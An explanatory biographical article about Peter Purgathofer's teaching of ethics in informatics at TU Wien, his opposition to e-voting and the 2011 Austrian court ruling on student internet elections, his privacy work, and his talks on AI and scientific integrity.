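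Writing the program also means deciding how the host behaves. If the host did not know where the car was, opened one of the other doors at random and happened not to reveal it, the two closed doors would be equally likely to hide the car. People who argue about the puzzle often leave their assumption about the host unstated, but a programmer has to put it into the code. The 10,000 rounds are evidence for the answer, while the reasoning about the two cases proves it, a distinction made in the chapter on mathematics.

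The chapter on responsible thinking applies a similar comparison to ethics. Students use three positions in moral philosophy to judge a controversial 2014 experiment on whether emotions spread through a social network. A consequentialist weighs the knowledge gained against any harm to users. A deontologist, who judges actions by duties and rules, may object that the users never gave proper consent, even if the harm was small. A virtue ethicist asks how a person of good character would have acted as a researcher.

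In the group project, three or four students watch a speculative video about technology, and each analyses it using a different way of thinking. They then discuss where their conclusions agree or conflict, write a joint paper and talk about it with a tutor.

### How students responded

Frauenberger and Purgathofer call the first run a success, mainly because of the feedback. Of 845 students, 193 (23 per cent) failed, all because they dropped out before completing the assignments. Few students answered the official evaluation survey, so the two teachers relied on informal comments and reflections students wrote for the final assignment. One student welcomed the reminder to engage critically with later courses. Another did not know at first what the course was teaching and saw its value only at the end.

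This evidence is limited because the reflections came from students who had stayed to the end and wrote them as coursework. The 193 who left may have had other views, or may have left for reasons unrelated to the course. Frauenberger and Purgathofer acknowledge they do not yet know whether the course achieves its main purpose, which is to change how students think during the rest of their degree.

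They argue that the social and technical sides of computing cannot be meaningfully separated, and they cite research recommending that ethics be taught continuously and within technical courses. A single introductory course can prepare students for this, but lecturers in programming, algorithms and databases would have to continue the teaching.

The course has nevertheless lasted and attracted interest elsewhere. In 2024, Purgathofer gave invited talks on it for a Norwegian centre for IT education, the University of Vienna, the University of Bayreuth in Germany, the IT University of Copenhagen and Linköping University in Sweden. It was on his course list again in the winter of 2025–26, along with a similar course for business informatics.

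Since October 2023, anyone who understands German has also been able to take a free online version of the university course, Purgathofer's *Ways of Thinking in Informatics* (2023), on the Austrian platform iMooX. It has eight lessons with videos, exercises and quizzes. Austria's ministry of education, science and research funded it. More than 1,500 people have enrolled, and active participants who answer at least 75 per cent of the quiz questions correctly receive a confirmation. The quizzes can test knowledge but cannot replace the discussion and criticism that the university course gets from its students.

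### Adversarial chatbots and language models

Purgathofer has also taught informatics students about ethics and responsible AI by having them design "adversarial chatbots". He, Astrid Weiss and two other colleagues published papers on this work in 2021 and 2023. As with the chapter on criminal thinking, students who have planned how a system could work against its users should find it easier to recognise and prevent this in their own products.

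Both papers describe teaching from before ChatGPT became widespread, when few people had used a chatbot that could converse convincingly on almost any subject. Students now use such chatbots every day, which makes the exercise more relevant. It also changes the exercise, because students can test how a widely used product treats them as well as invent a harmful one.

Language models also affect Purgathofer's large courses. The 2017 assessment scheme gave most of the marks for written reviews and work submitted online. Students can now have a language model write both, and in the worst case two students would exchange machine-written assignments and reviews and learn nothing from either. A project group's conversation with a tutor and an evening of board games with other students are harder to delegate. Purgathofer has discussed AI in teaching and academic writing in his recent talks.

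### Teaching prizes

Purgathofer won an E-Learning Award for 2007/2008, around the time he started slidecasting, and faculty teaching awards in 2010 and 2018. In 2021 he received recognition at Ars Docendi, the Austrian state prize for university teaching, and in 2022 he won a special prize for digital teaching.

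## Public talks and media appearances on voting, privacy and AI

Purgathofer teaches first-year students to ask what computing does to society, and he has raised the same question in public since at least 2007. His first main subject was e-voting.

### E-voting

In 2007 Purgathofer gave two talks on electronic voting in Vienna. TU Wien lists them as "eVoting", at the event metaday 3, and "the many dimensions of security in eVoting", at the security conference DeepSec. In an undated entry on his personal site, which appears among entries from 2015 and 2016, he writes of his "strict opposition against e-voting". He gives no reasons there, but Barbara Ondrisek, whose dissertation he was supervising when he gave the talks, made a detailed case for caution.

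In *Sicherheit elektronischer Wahlen*, Ondrisek (2008) argues that nobody can guarantee the security of an e-voting system without examining all its parts, how they connect and how each affects the whole. Good encryption is not enough if someone can tamper with the computer, or if a confusing screen leads people to choose the wrong candidate. Ondrisek wanted a technical approach that would also reflect her critical view of electronic elections, and she thanks Purgathofer for his enthusiasm. She calls part of her analysis "Dimensionen der Sicherheit" (dimensions of security), which is close to the title of his DeepSec talk, so the two probably saw the subject similarly.

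She developed a method for rating and comparing e-voting systems, with a checklist of 16 areas. For example, officials should check before, during and after the election that nobody has altered the source code, and two officials must approve any critical step, including cancelling a vote. Several items concern HCI, Purgathofer's field. The ballot should fit on one screen without scrolling and list the parties in the same order as on paper, and voters should be able to check and change their choice before submitting it.

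Some of Ondrisek's safeguards depend on paper. The machine prints each vote anonymously, and the printout goes into a ballot box in case of a recount. She suggests recounting about 5 per cent of the paper ballots by hand and accepting a difference of at most 1 per cent from the electronic result. In a close election, a difference that size could be more than the winner's lead. The method works only at polling stations, because people who vote from home have no ballot box for the printout.

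Organised opposition to e-voting was stronger abroad than in Austria at the time, judging by Ondrisek's survey. She lists campaigns against voting computers in the Netherlands, France, Belgium and the United States, among others. The three Austrian e-voting initiatives on her list mainly ran trials, held conferences and published work, and she describes the founder of one, Robert Krimmer, as an advocate of e-voting.

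### The student election of 2009

Austria first used internet voting in May 2009, in the elections to the national student union. Austria's Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2011) later described the procedure. Students could vote online from 18 to 22 May, the week before the paper vote. They proved their identity with a *Bürgerkarte* (citizen card), a form of electronic identification. The system kept their votes encrypted until the last day of the paper vote, when the election commission used its electronic keys to decrypt and count them. If fewer than three people had voted online for a body, the commission had to delete their votes and invite them to vote again, presumably because such a small result could reveal how they had voted.

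The main argument for the system was that it gave students another way to vote. Krimmer, Ehringfeld and Traxl state this as the system's aim in *The use of E-voting in the austrian federation of students elections 2009* (2010) and call the system one of the most sophisticated Austrian e-government projects of the year. Scytl's voting software cost €66,000, according to the science ministry's written answer to a question in parliament (BM für Wissenschaft und Forschung, *Anfragebeantwortung*, 2009).

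The science minister defended e-voting before the court. He argued that an additional way to vote followed from the constitution's democratic principle, that the citizen card ensured people voted in person, and that encryption kept their votes secret. He also pointed out that paper voters have to trust others, because only officials and observers from the competing groups may watch the count. Each group could likewise send one person to inspect the source code of the voting software.

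This comparison is partly fair. An observer at a paper count needs to be able to see and count, while someone inspecting source code needs expertise and a lot of time. One of the student groups, the Green and Alternative Students, told the court that nobody could have assessed the code in the nine hours available.

Supporters of e-voting also hoped it would raise turnout. Alexander Leiningen-Westerburg of Siemens spoke at a conference in Vienna in 2009, and snurb.info's notes on the talk, *Important Lessons for Vendors of e-Voting Systems*, report little sign so far that e-voting increased participation and only limited evidence that it brought in more citizens living abroad. At the same conference, Cornelia Wagner spoke about how acceptable people had found the student election. She described a continuing battle between promoters, who saw opportunities to consult citizens better, and sceptics,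 who pointed to a lack of trust (Bruns 2009, *Trust and Distrust in the Austrian Student Council e-Elections*).

The representatives of TU Wien's informatics students (FSINF) were among the sceptics. The day before online voting began, they warned in their *Statement on e-voting* (2009) that nobody could guarantee that people voting over the internet were free from outside influence. They made the same objection to postal voting, which Austria had introduced in 2007. This problem comes from voting outside a polling station, so better software would not solve it.

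### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Student groups contested the results at eight universities, including TU Wien. The election commissions and then the ministry rejected their objections, so the groups took the matter to the Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof). On 13 December 2011 the court found the e-voting rules in the student election regulation unlawful and annulled those still in force.

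The court objected mainly that the regulation was too vague. By law, e-voting had to keep votes secret and allow the election commission to carry out all its usual tasks. A voting system has to identify each voter and then make it impossible to link them to their vote. The regulation named three techniques for this, but only as examples. With blind signatures, an authority confirms that a ballot comes from an eligible voter without being able to read it. A mixer shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can trace them by their order of arrival. Homomorphic encryption allows officials to add up votes without decrypting each one. The court decided that the regulation itself had to specify the procedure or technical system, so that the result could be reliably verified, as the law required.

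The judges required that the commission itself be able to check the essential steps of the election without experts or special knowledge, and certification by experts could not replace this check. They reasoned that errors and manipulation are harder to detect in electronic elections than in paper ones and can do more damage. Someone who wants to change 10,000 paper votes usually has to reach many ballot boxes, while one change to a program could affect every vote. Ondrisek discusses this difference as "retail" versus "wholesale" fraud. The court required precautions even though nobody had claimed that hackers broke the secrecy of the 2009 vote.

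The other reason was that online voting had run from Monday to Friday of the previous week, although the law required the election to run from Tuesday to Thursday. Ondrisek had already recommended in her 2008 checklist that electronic and conventional voting begin and end at the same time. She also called for the commission and observers to have access to the source code, which the regulation allowed, and for an independent body's test report to be public. The court took a similar view on publication, and criticised the regulation for not providing for a transparent review with results open to the interested public.

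The ruling does not go as far as Purgathofer's opposition to e-voting. The court had no constitutional objection to the law that permitted e-voting in student elections, partly because the constitution's rules for parliamentary and municipal elections do not apply to the student union. A more detailed regulation could therefore have brought e-voting back. In practice, though, officials without special knowledge probably could not check an internet voting system. Supporters can point to "end-to-end" systems, which Ondrisek also discusses. These give voters a receipt they can compare with a public list to check that their vote is there, without revealing how they voted, although most people would still have to rely on experts to confirm that the method works.

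Purgathofer has also looked for other uses of the internet in politics. On his personal site, he announced a short talk at an event on online participation, which he described as a way to "offset" his opposition to e-voting. In 2017 he supervised two theses on voting advice websites, one of them about the Austrian site wahlkabine.at. Such sites compare users' answers with parties' positions. A fault can mislead users but cannot change the vote count in an election. However, the answers reveal political opinions that many people would want to keep private.

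### Privacy and surveillance

Purgathofer's chapter "Eine kleine Geschichte der Überwachung" (a little history of surveillance) appeared in 2007 in *1984.exe*, a collection on the social, political and legal aspects of surveillance technology. In 2010 he published a short history of steganography in a book on covert communication. Steganography is meant to hide that a message exists, while encryption only makes it unreadable.

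In 2016 he gave the opening speech at Privacy Week in Vienna, on privacy in the digital age. TU Wien gives only the title of the speech. Three theses he supervised on the subject tried to make surveillance visible to the people it affects. In 2011 Naber designed a social media system for documenting video surveillance in public places. In 2016 Gansterer examined how Austrian websites track their visitors, and in 2020 Pratsch visualised the flow of advertising data on Austrian news sites.

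Showing users how they are tracked is useful, but it leaves most of the work to them. Readers who learn that a news site passes on their data can block the tracking if they know how, or stop reading if they can do without the site. A 2019 thesis by Avdosieva instead presented design patterns to help online services comply with the EU's data protection law. This approach fits Purgathofer's interest in the responsibility of designers. He announced a keynote on that subject for a user experience conference in Graz in November 2017, and called algorithms designers' "newest material".

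### Press, broadcasting and the podcast

Purgathofer's most widely reported project was a do-it-yourself scanner for the Kindle, Amazon's e-book reader, which he built in 2013 to show that copy-protecting digital media is futile. According to his personal site, a video of the project had more than 250,000 views on Vimeo, and many large online outlets and most local newspapers covered it. He also mentions an in-depth article on the technology site AllThingsD and coverage in *Neural*, a print magazine on digital media and art.

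The scanner shows that copy protection can stop people from copying an e-book's file, but not from photographing the text on the screen. Calling copy protection "futile" is still too strong, because scanning a book page by page takes time and equipment, and a publisher may be satisfied if the protection discourages most customers from sharing their books. But it cannot stop a determined person, and others can then pass on the copy that person makes.

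Purgathofer appeared in *Computerspiele jenseits der Klischees* (computer games beyond the clichés), a television report by Catherine Radam on games and violence. He had given a talk on the subject in 2007 and published a chapter on it in 2008. In September 2012 the Austrian technology site futurezone mentioned him and his institute as a breeding ground for small game developers. The founders of one such studio, Broken Rules, had developed the concept and prototype of their first game, *And Yet It Moves*, in one of the institute's courses.

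Tim Pritlove interviewed Purgathofer in 2009 for episode 131 of the German podcast Chaosradio Express. In 2012 Purgathofer started his own podcast, "peter purgathofer spricht mit…" (peter purgathofer talks to…), which he published weekly at first, mostly in German. He describes the episodes as conversations of one to two hours with an outstanding person about subjects they both know well. In June 2015 he moderated a panel with the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, the open-source advocate Danese Cooper and the philosopher Rafael Capurro.

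### AI as a technology

In September 2015, Purgathofer gave a talk at TU Wien called "Software will take over the World", a title he calls "rather provocative". He also announced he would take part in a panel on the future of society under AI, apparently in November 2017.

The titles of two later talks suggest that Purgathofer was sceptical about claims made for AI. *Künstliche »Intelligenz«*, which he gave for a general audience at the fuTUre fit Convention in Vienna on 18 November 2024, has quotation marks around only the word for intelligence. On 23 January 2025 he spoke about AI in personnel management at the headquarters of the Austrian railways, under the subtitle "des Computers neue Kleider" (the computer's new clothes). In Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", swindlers sell an emperor clothes that do not exist, and nobody at court dares to admit it. Purgathofer may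 have meant that firms were buying something without substance, or that familiar software had returned under a fashionable name.

AI has advanced much since then. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The emperor's clothes are therefore a poor comparison for AI in general, but they may still suit a particular product for selecting job applicants, since success in mathematics does not show that a system can judge people fairly. Fairness would have been an obvious concern at the January talk, which took place on a platform for equal opportunities. However capable a program is, it can repeat the prejudices behind a firm's past hiring decisions if it learns from them.

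### AI and scientific institutions

Most of Purgathofer's recent talks on AI concern universities and research. In December 2024 he spoke at a meeting in Vienna on digital culture and scientific integrity. A week later he gave a talk on tools and mechanisms for research ethics, as part of an expert mission to support legislation on academic integrity. In January 2025 he discussed AI in teaching and ethics at an event on writing university theses.

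In the abstract of *open science, open source, open society*, a talk he gave in Vienna on 13 May 2026, Purgathofer (2026) writes that the central ideas of science emerged in close connection with open and critical discussion. He argues that modern universities find it very difficult to uphold these ideals because of limited funding, the demands of publishing and the practical limits of open debate. He says the sudden arrival of text-generating AI makes the resulting practice absurd and leaves researchers "amid the ruins of the mechanisms intended to guarantee scientific integrity".

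Only the last step of this argument is about AI. Purgathofer thinks research had already moved far from its ideals, so a ban on language models would not bring them back. He does not explain in the abstract how AI makes the practice absurd, but a likely reason is that universities and funders treat a list of papers as evidence of research. This was more reasonable when a plausible paper took weeks or months to write. A language model can now produce one in minutes, while a careful reviewer still needs hours to judge it. Student peer review in his own courses has the same weakness.

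"Ruins" is too strong for some fields. A mathematician can check a proof in Lean without trusting the person or machine that wrote it, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Most research has no comparable test, since a well-written account of an experiment does not show that the experiment took place.

Open science is a partial remedy, because if researchers publish their data and code, others can repeat the analysis instead of relying on the text. Purgathofer gave a talk on open science in Innsbruck in 2016. According to TU Wien's *programme open science day 2026*, he also spoke in a session on the European Open Science Cloud, a shared infrastructure for research data. Such infrastructure makes checking easier, but researchers will have little time to check each other's work as long as universities mainly reward new papers.

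In 2024 Purgathofer supervised a thesis by Ruf on automatically verifying the references in scientific literature. Language models sometimes invent references, and a program can quickly check whether a cited paper exists. Checking whether the paper supports the claim is harder, because it requires judging what both texts mean.
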